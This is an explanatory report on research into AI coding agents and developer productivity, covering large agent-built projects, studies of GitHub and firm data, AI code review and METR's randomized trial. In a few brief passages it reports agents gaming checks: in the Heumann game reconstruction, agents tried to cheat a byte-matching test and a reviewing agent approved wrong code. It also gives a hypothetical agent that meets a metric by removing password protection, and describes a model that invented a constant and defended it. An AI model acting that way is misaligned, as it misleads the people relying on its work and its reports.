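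Deng calls the figures a "soft upper bound" on the real gain, mainly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests, with about 47% of the estimated hours, were work of this kind. The judging model also tended to give longer times than people did, and its estimates were for an engineer with general experience, whereas staff mostly work on what they know best. Nobody codes with AI all day, either. Someone who gets a 4x saving for four hours and spends another four in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. When several staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below Deng's central figure. The bound is soft because Deng did not measure AI use outside Claude Code, where people might gain even more, though Deng thought this unlikely for these seven.

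The link with concurrency is also weaker than it looks from the top row. Person F ran more agents at once than D but saved less, and A differed from everyone else in hours as well as in agents. Deng doesn't infer causation, and suspects that some of the extra parallel work is less valuable. The measure of success may also be biased toward people who run many sessions, because the judging model counts a task as successful if the user moves on without complaint, and someone following ten sessions has less time to complain about any of them. Even so, Deng concludes that trials in which developers take one issue at a time may miss part of what AI can do.

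Epoch AI adapted this method to the public repository where OpenAI develops Codex. Three AI models each estimated how many hours one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request, and Epoch AI used the median estimate. It then split those hours over the days on which the contributor made commits and added up each person's hours for each day. The results cover 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026.

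The 24-hour threshold is the most informative, because nobody could do that much work by hand in a day, even without sleeping. A determined person might reach the 12-hour threshold alone in a very long working day.

| Quarter | Days counted | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
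| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first quarter has few days of data, so the rise since the second half of 2025 is better evidence. The levels are much less certain than the trend. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and if the middle estimate is double the true figure, a 24-hour day is actually a 12-hour one. An error like that would probably affect every quarter, so it would distort the trend less, unless agents have started writing longer code for the same purpose. Like Deng, Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different. The repository also doesn't show whether a contributor's 24-hour day came from one mandate or from a dozen tickets running side by side.

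### What people supplied to the large builds

The most striking evidence for broad mandates comes from projects in which agents worked for days or weeks. Most accounts of these projects come from companies that sell the models or tools, so it helps to look at what people contributed and what was wrong with the results.

The project closest to a broad mandate was a web browser that Cursor's agents wrote from scratch in January 2026. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

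People chose the goal and, after some failures, how to divide roles among the agents. In an earlier version, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file. Twenty of them did about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin says Cursor's long-running projects used trillions of tokens but gives no price. Fortune (2026) described such systems as expensive and not ready for production, and the browser as buggy and incomplete.

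A month later Anthropic published an experiment with a much clearer target. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. It had to compile Linux. The agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, using just under $20,000 of computing, and the compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites. Nobody assigned tasks. Each agent usually picked the next obvious problem and wrote a small file to claim it, so that no other agent would take it.

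Carlini spent most of the effort on tests. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, Carlini set up automatic checks that blocked such changes. When they moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. A failure then showed which files to look at, so each agent could work on different ones.

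The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated was less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limits, but the agents often broke something else in the process. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, called the result a competent textbook implementation in a review excerpted by the blogger Simon Willison. Still, the project shows how fast the range of possible tasks has grown. When Carlini gave earlier models the same job, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

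OpenAI's team had no existing program to copy. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines in five months, without anyone writing code by hand. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time but doesn't say what it cost. The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and wrote a prompt for each task, so they still delegated much of the work as scoped tasks. They mainly handed over review to the agents, which checked one another's changes and often merged their own. People could review the changes but didn't have to.

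The team could do this because it had set a fixed structure for the code and, with Codex's help, written automatic rules to reject changes that broke it. Progress was slow until these were in place. The agents also copied weak patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their principles and scheduled agents to find violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether code produced this way will remain coherent over several years.

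Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software". In July, Cursor tried again with SQLite, a widely used database. The agents had to rebuild it from its 835-page documentation, without knowing that a hidden test suite existed. After four hours the four versions, each using a different mix of models, passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four eventually passed every one. They cost between $1,339 and $10,565, and the cheapest used an expensive model to plan and a cheap one to do the work.

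Cursor also ran its older system on the same task with the same models. In one run, agents made 68,000 commits in two hours, with more than 70,000 conflicts between their changes. Planners with no information about each other's work had produced three separate SQL packages. With one mix of models, both systems ended up passing every test, but the new system's database engine was 9,908 lines long and the old system's was 64,305. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because the results didn't show that a team would have more than six times as much code to maintain with the old system.

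The most useful result so far is probably the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun, written in a language called Zig, kept having memory errors that Rust's compiler would reject. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it. In 11 days in May, about 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust, for roughly $165,000 at list prices.

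Sumner first spent three hours with Claude deciding how to translate each pattern in the old language into the new one. The agents then tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, they began undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so Sumner forbade those commands. Two other agents checked each piece of new code for faults, and the whole program had to pass an existing test suite with a million checks.

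Claude Code had been running on the Rust version of Bun for nearly a month before Sumner published his account, according to Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the rewrite fixed 128 bugs. The new code reads like a line-by-line translation, though, and the team still has to reduce the parts that Rust's safety checks don't cover. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* warns that a similar rewrite needs an extremely thorough test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well.

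Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, but adds that nobody would have done it. The team would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time. Deng discounts time savings because some of the work would not otherwise have been done, but here that extra work was worth having. Large delegations can be most valuable for projects that nobody would otherwise attempt, and hours saved is a poor measure of that value.

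The compiler, the database and the Bun rewrite were still scoped delegation, though on a very large scale, because a person set the goal and the test of success before the agents began. The agents chose many of the steps but did not decide what was worth building. The browser project gave agents more freedom and had the worst result. That comparison is rough, since the browser was also the earliest project and used weaker models, but none of these cases shows agents doing well with a goal as loose as "reduce the number of lost accounts".

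### When one mandate beats ten tickets

The break-even example can show what a mandate has to achieve, again with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose one mandate replaces ten of the earlier tickets, which would take 1,200 minutes by hand. The developer spends 40 minutes writing it, against 100 for ten tickets. She spends 300 minutes reviewing the result, against 250, because she also has to judge whether the agent chose the right problems. Suppose too that the outcome is all or nothing, so that if the agent fails she does everything herself. If *p* is the chance of success, her expected cost in minutes is

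40 + 300 + (1 − *p*) × 1,200.

Ten tickets take her 10 × 71 = 710 minutes, so the mandate must succeed about 69% of the time to match them. If it succeeded 70% of the time, as the tickets do, it would save her ten minutes, because she would spend an hour less on writing and 50 minutes more on review. Better agents barely change this, because with a perfect agent the mandate would take her 340 minutes and the tickets 350.

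If review takes 100 minutes instead, the mandate matches the tickets at a success rate of about 53%, and a perfect agent would make her more than eight times as fast as she is working by hand. In this example, every 120 minutes she takes off the review lowers the success rate she needs by ten percentage points. The case for mandates therefore depends much more on faster review than on the time she saves by not writing tickets.

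But faster checking would help with tickets too. If reviewing each ticket also took a third as long, ten tickets would take about 543 minutes and the mandate would need 66%. Mandates do better than tickets only if one check can cover the whole result in much less time than checking each part. Bun's test suite did something like this for a translation. The developer could check whether the number of lost accounts falls, which takes almost no time, but the agent could pass that check by removing the protection against stolen passwords.

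Some teams do manage with very little code review. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a chip company that did not review code by default because its testing was good enough that review added little. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu credits its testing specialists, whom few software teams employ.

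The example so far understates the case for mandates because it assumes that someone has already worked out what the ten problems are. If that takes 40 of the 120 minutes on each ticket, as in the earlier variation, ten tickets take 990 minutes. An agent with a mandate also identifies the problems, so it needs a success rate of only about 46%. But a developer who hasn't studied the problems will take longer to judge the solutions, and two extra hours of review would raise the required rate back to 56%.

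Whether the developer can use a partial success matters even more. If the mandate has ten independent parts and all of them must work, each part needs to succeed about 96% of the time to give the mandate the 69% chance of success it needs to match the tickets. If each part succeeds 70% of the time, all ten will work only about 3% of the time, and the expected time is about 1,500 minutes, longer than doing everything by hand. If the developer can keep the parts that work and redo the others, the expected time drops to 700 minutes, or 500 with the shorter review.

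She can do that only if she can tell which parts are sound and separate them from the rest. The developer Maurice Heumann learned this while using agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 video game, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. The first month's code was easy to read but wrong, with some logic missing and some invented. A reviewing agent had approved it because it had no objective standard to apply and the other agents' comments justified the changes. Salvaging that month's work took longer than starting again would have. In the example, if salvaging a failed mandate takes the developer 200 minutes on top of redoing the work, the success rate she needs rises from 69% to 74%.

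Heumann then added an automatic check that compares each reconstructed function with the original game, byte by byte. The agents at first tried to cheat it, and Heumann had to close the loopholes. By October 2026, 83% of the functions matched, and each match remains valid even if the agents don't finish the others.

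## The view that review and release set the limit

In the worked examples, faster checking helped the developer with both tickets and mandates, and without it even a perfect agent made her only about three and a half times as fast. Some economists conclude more broadly that if people must review, merge and release whatever agents write, the amount of software that reaches users depends mainly on how fast people do those things, and much less on whether an agent received ten tickets or one broad goal. On this view, AI should lead to a lot more code but only a little more finished software. Researchers can test this prediction because GitHub and ticket trackers record each stage.

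### Gains from code to release

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot and when. Developers tend to try new tools during busy periods, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make the tool look responsible for output that came from the busy period. To avoid this, they matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding weeks. For 30 weeks, they compared each developer's output with that developer's own earlier average.

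The economists left the year's gap because someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. The gap also means that anything else that sped developers up in 2025 is attributed to the tool. As a check, the economists ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed a short burst of activity and no lasting gain. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, settled at about 23% more commits, which the economists treat as the most that leftover bias could explain. By comparison, interactive agents raised commits by 109%.

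The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had faded.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects contributed to | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

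Adding the effects across each row, with some rounding, gives the paper's best-known figures. Commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with interactive agents as well, and by 180% with all three tools, while releases rise by 30%. The sums are a little artificial because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody in the data went through the whole sequence. The release total also leaves out background agents, which cannot publish releases and for which the study has no separate release estimate. It is fairer to compare the 30% with the 145% rise in commits from the first two tools, which means about a fifth of the gain in commits reached releases.

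The percentages are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a full-time professional who doubles her output. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Weighting the four quarters by their normal output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits.

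The release figures have weaknesses of their own. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the economists dropped everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters and excluded people who released something for the first time with an agent's help, arguably the largest gain. The effect also varied by tool, from 29% more releases among Claude Code adopters to almost no change among adopters of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The count also ignores how much each release contains, so a project that publishes a version on the first of every month would show no gain even if each version contained many more improvements.

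The data cover only public repositories and miss many users. When the economists checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they found that it had identified 24% of the people using Copilot's background agent. Those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public repositories, so the study captures most of that work but provides little evidence about other users.

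After release, software still needs users. Apple's App Store took in 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration. Yet in the three stores where Demirer and colleagues could track use over time, each month's new apps attracted no more ratings or downloads in total during their first three months than before. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

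The additional apps may be worse. People may also have only so much attention for new apps, in which case use would stay flat even if every app were excellent and nobody had to review any code. The economists cannot tell these explanations apart, and they note that the newest apps have had little time to attract users.

### The production model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by treating software as a production line with the six stages in the table. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with the work that people or AI do at that stage.

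AI can contribute to a stage of software development by making a person faster, as autocomplete does with typing. It can also produce the output itself, but then a developer can use only the changes she has time to review, however many the agents write. She can raise that limit by spending more time on review or by reviewing more output per hour. People are no longer needed in a stage only when its AI output needs no review.

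The loss at each stage depends largely on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is well above 1, extra code can largely make up for scarce review. If σ is zero, code and review are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra code is useless without more review.

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while people's work at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

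[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much a stage's output responds to a small increase in its input. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code leads to about 0.5% more output. The economists estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3.

For example, if θ = 0.5 and the amount of code triples, A^ρ is 3^(−3), or about 0.037. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by (0.5 × 0.037 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.24, so three times as much code produces only 24% more. If the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the factor becomes 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Tripling the code therefore achieves nearly all the possible gain. One stage later, the tripling increases output by only about 10%.

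The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With θ still at 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling from 1.26x to 2x, and it reaches 8x if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's argument that firms will eventually remove the human overseer. An estimate of 0.25 gives a lower ceiling than Amdahl's law does.

The economists estimated both parameters from autocomplete because it acts only on the first stage. The best fit was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. Given a 228% increase in lines, these values predict 54% more files (51% measured), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%).

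That is a close match, but it comes from adjusting two parameters to fit five numbers, and the economists call the result suggestive. Most of the drop in gains also happens between lines of code and files, before any colleague has looked at the work. More verbose code might explain part of that drop, though the economists doubt it for autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The gains clearly shrink from stage to stage, but the fit alone can't show that review is what reduces them.

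The formula also holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, which keeps the mathematics manageable. In practice, as the economists acknowledge, a developer who types less can review more. Any such shift in time raises the ceiling above 1.26x.

### Why the model favors autonomy

When a tool takes over a later stage, fewer stages remain in which its gain can shrink. Autocomplete speeds up the first stage, which leaves five more before a release. A background agent that opens pull requests leaves only two. With the fitted values, doubling the lines of code leads to about 8% more releases, while doubling pull requests leads to about 25% more.

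The data for the newer tools support the same conclusion. If interactive agents only wrote code faster, the model would predict that their 741% increase in lines would raise releases by about 9%, hardly different from autocomplete. The measured gain was 20%. Background agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which makes sense if they are good at opening pull requests, not just at writing code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward the end of the development process and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

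This argument supports giving agents autonomy and authority more than it supports giving them broad goals. An agent with a mandate opens a pull request at the same stage of the process as a background agent with a one-sentence ticket. The mandate also lets the agent choose the task. If that choice comes before the coding, then automating it is like automating the first stage, and most of the gain is lost before it reaches users. Holders of the third view could therefore argue that mandates add little until people no longer limit the later stages.

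But the model measures the number of releases, not how much each is worth. In the earlier example, an agent that discovered why customers were losing their accounts might produce one release, the same number as an agent that changed the color of a button. If broad mandates help mainly by letting agents find better problems, the evidence on stages would leave out most of their value.

### Review delays inside companies

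Public repositories leave out most of the software that companies build for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, tickets and calendar entries.

Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet done so or never did. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have developed along similar lines. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by noting that procurement, which includes security reviews, legal approval and pilots, takes longer at some firms than at others for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. But a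 firm that gets through procurement quickly may also be better run, which would make the tools look more effective than they are.

AI assistants (autocomplete and chat) raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, probably because Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tool.

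They measured finished work by the tickets that teams resolved, meaning the code was live, and by the "epics" they completed, which are whole features or projects. Neither number changed significantly after a firm adopted agents. The estimates were slightly positive, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12% above the average before adoption. A firm might therefore be finishing 5% or 10% more work without the study detecting it. It is very unlikely to be finishing 23% more, which was the gain in pull requests, so at best about half of that gain reached completed tickets.

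Chen and Stratton found no evidence that tickets had grown, which would mean that the same number now represents more work. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each ticket, and the average did not change. Their measure leaves out work for which nobody writes a ticket. If a developer notices a small fault and has an agent fix it, the repair adds to the pull requests but may never appear in the tracker.

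Employment didn't change measurably either. For agents, the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, and the share of employees who review code grew by 14%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* adds that the share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled.

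If a firm opens 23% more pull requests and each stays open 49% longer, about 83% more are open at any moment (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83), which leaves colleagues a lot of unfinished work to track. But delay alone doesn't reduce output. A team can merge 23% more changes even if each one merges three and a half days later than before. If finished work isn't increasing, there must be another cause as well, perhaps that teams are abandoning more changes or need more of them to complete each ticket.

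The number of changes sent back suggests that quality is part of the problem, and Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to affect the quality of code as well as the quantity. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version of the study that covered 500 companies, wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Both could be right if the reviews are longer because reviewers are catching the additional faults before the code goes live.

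In a raw comparison of its customers, Jellyfish reported that firms in the top quarter for AI adoption completed pull requests at twice the rate of low adopters. But firms that adopt AI eagerly differ from the rest in many other ways. Chen and Stratton tried to remove this selection effect when they studied the same company's customers, and found a gain of 23%.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

If review limits output, the natural remedy is to have AI review the code too, and firms had begun to do this before the data ended. UA.News reports that by March 2026, 80% of the companies in the sample used some AI tool for code review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's count of more than 60 million reviews by Copilot, a tenfold increase in less than a year, with an agent involved in over one in five reviews on the platform.

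Early results from public projects are discouraging. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) sorted pull requests from a dataset of agent-written code by who had commented on them. People had merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people reviewed. Excluding those still open in either group, the merge rates were 56% and 76%.

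Chowdhury and colleagues then looked at the 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that were closed without merging. In 59 of them, fewer than a third of the AI's comments mentioned anything serious, such as a crash, a security hole or a design fault. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, and advise teams to use AI for narrow checks and require a person's approval. A larger analysis they cite found that developers acted on 60% of human comments and 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI tools.

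The causation could easily run the other way. When no maintainer comments on a proposal, often no maintainer wants it, and it would probably have failed whatever the AI wrote. Chowdhury and colleagues also measured noise only in the closed proposals, not in the 127 that people merged, so we can't tell whether noisy comments are more common among the failures.

The more direct test is to let AI approve at least some changes without human review. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes how the software company Assembled tried this. After its engineers took up coding agents, they opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more, and the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16. The company then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Wang, its chief technology officer, calls the early results very promising. Whether they last depends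 on how well the tool recognizes low-risk changes, since a risky change that it misjudges will now reach the main codebase without a person seeing it. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, whose agents often merge their own work, went further, but only after it had written automatic rules that reject badly structured code.

Another argument is that people should stay in the review stage however good the tools become. A developer's essay, *the final bottleneck*, starts from the belief that a machine cannot be accountable for what it does, so a person must answer for the software and has to understand it to do so. It describes an imagined process in which customers' complaints go straight to machines, which write fixes for other machines to review and for people "to rubber stamp in the morning." On this argument, review takes time because someone has to be responsible for the software. A company could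 save that time by accepting that nobody is responsible, and competition may push some companies to do so.

### Other possible limits

Some people doubt that review is the stage that limits delivery. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, proposes that teams count the changes that have passed review but haven't reached users. If many are waiting, reviewing faster would only lengthen that queue. A team that releases once a month could halve its review time and deliver nothing sooner. The company has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but a team can easily make the count and quickly see where its changes are held up.

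IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, 85% of whom agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab also sells tools for the later stages of development. According to the accompanying report, work now waits at compliance, security scanning, deployment and incident response. Some of these are easier to automate than judgment about a design, so automation would probably remove a limit at deployment sooner than one at review.

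The age of the evidence matters too. In both large studies the coding data stop in March 2026, before Cursor and Anthropic introduced their Projects and before the newest models. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, Demirer and colleagues saw the gain in commits rise sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so better models were already changing the coding stage. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample had adopted agents by the end of the period, but that many were still working out how and when to use them. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI writes code that needs less checking, but their data did not yet show this.

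### Evidence that would settle the matter

Neither study recorded what developers asked the agents to do. Demirer and colleagues know which tool a person used, and Chen and Stratton know when a firm adopted one, so ten careful tickets and one sweeping mandate look the same in both datasets. The claim that task size matters less than the later stages is therefore inferred from how gains shrink, and nobody has tested it directly.

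A large company could test this view by randomly assigning some teams to delegate by ticket and others by mandate, all on the same release schedule. Within each group, half the teams could let AI approve low-risk changes while the other half kept human review for everything. After six months, the company would count the features customers use and the faults that reached customers. If the third view is right, letting AI approve low-risk changes should raise output much more than switching from tickets to mandates. If mandates beat tickets by a wide margin even where people review every change, choosing better problems matters more than the production model implies.

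Chen and Stratton's method could also provide an easier test. Firms will let AI approve code at different times, just as they adopted agents at different times, so researchers could see whether completed tickets start to rise after each firm makes the change. They could also extend the original comparison past March 2026. If finished work remains below the 12% ceiling after another year of better models and more practice, it will be hard to keep blaming the adjustment period.

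## Are developers faster with AI? The randomized trials

All three views assume that an agent saves the developer time on the task at hand. The large studies of GitHub and of Jellyfish's customers could not test this directly, because they had to infer what adopters would have done without AI from people or firms that had not adopted it. In a randomized trial, researchers assign AI to developers or tasks at random, so the two groups differ in other ways only by luck, and researchers can calculate how big a difference luck is likely to produce.

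### Trials of autocomplete

The first trials tested autocomplete. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou, Cihon and colleagues paid programmers to write a JavaScript HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster.

Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company then ran trials on ordinary work, each giving a random part of its developers access to an autocomplete tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. Demirer and colleagues cite this figure in their study of GitHub. If working hours stayed the same, a 26% increase means about 21% less time per task.

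The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an effect from about 6% to 46%. Each company's experiment was noisy, and the results varied between companies. Less experienced developers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it. This left open how AI affects people who already know their code well.

### METR's 2025 trial

A set exercise is easy to time, but most programming looks nothing like it, and models were probably trained on many simple web servers. A count of finished pull requests can rise when developers split the same work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial that avoids both problems.

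The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests that they wanted to deal with anyway, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change which tasks the researchers counted.

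The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 randomly assigned to allow AI and 110 to forbid it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR trained them briefly in Cursor and paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens, sent their pull requests through the project's normal review, and reported how long each task had taken, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

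Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions, but their forecasts were even further off. The economists expected AI to save 39% of the time, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%.

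### How METR calculated the 19%

Some tasks take ten minutes and others take four hours, so a plain comparison of averages depends heavily on which tasks happen to land in which group. Becker and colleagues therefore used each developer's own forecast as a measure of difficulty. They fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the forecast for doing it without AI, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β describes a percentage change that is the same for short and long tasks. The change in time is e^β − 1, and a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

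The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the result could not influence them. The forecasts also predicted well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so a plain comparison of averages, without adjusting for the forecasts, would have overstated the slowdown at 34%.

The slowdown held up under other methods. Measuring time from the screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the reports on the same tasks. Reviewers had not yet looked at 27 of the pull requests, so METR estimated how much work would follow review. Extreme assumptions about that work still gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. In three of the 54 labeled recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI, the developer used it anyway.

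The evidence that AI slowed developers down is weaker than the evidence that it fell short of what everyone expected. The confidence interval for the slowdown barely excludes zero, and a method that also accounts for which developers were sampled gives a somewhat wider interval. But a 20% time saving is far outside it.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. The developers kept using it because they thought it helped. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including overconfidence.

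The other four explain why it didn't. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. The projects were large and complex, and the tools sometimes edited unrelated parts of them. Much of what contributors needed to know was unwritten, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because an older version depended on it. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

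The researchers also labeled what developers were doing in 74 of the recordings, about every ten seconds. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, reviewing, waiting and doing nothing visible. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

It is less clear whether practice would have helped. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This person had been slower with AI, and including them brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Neither estimate is reliable, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups. Becker and colleagues call their whole analysis of causes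 speculative for the same reason.

One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser, published an account of 19 tasks done over a month of weekends, nine with AI and ten without. With AI, a performance problem that the maintainer expected to solve in half an hour took more than four hours, as did a batch of tests expected to take one hour. The agent didn't follow conventions that were clear from the neighboring test files. While implementing part of a web standard, one model made up a constant that wasn't in the standard and then produced long arguments for it. After the maintainer had refined the prompt at length, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row before making mistakes again.

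The maintainer found some of the AI tasks more fun, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but did not think they went faster. The maintainer now proposes to write detailed tickets with suggestions for how to make each change, run all nine agents at once, and review one agent's work while another is stuck. This approach combines narrowly scoped tasks with many agents working at once. The trial had little chance to measure it, because the maintainer worked on one task at a time and the first background agents came out around the time METR stopped collecting data.

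### Felt speed and measured speed

Rush, one of the trial's authors, told IBM's Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed so badly. Part of the reason may be that developers know how long a task took with AI but have to guess how long it would have taken without it. If AI made the work feel easier, they may guess too high. Several participants did say that AI made the work less effortful. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which would be reasonable if they cared more about ease than speed.

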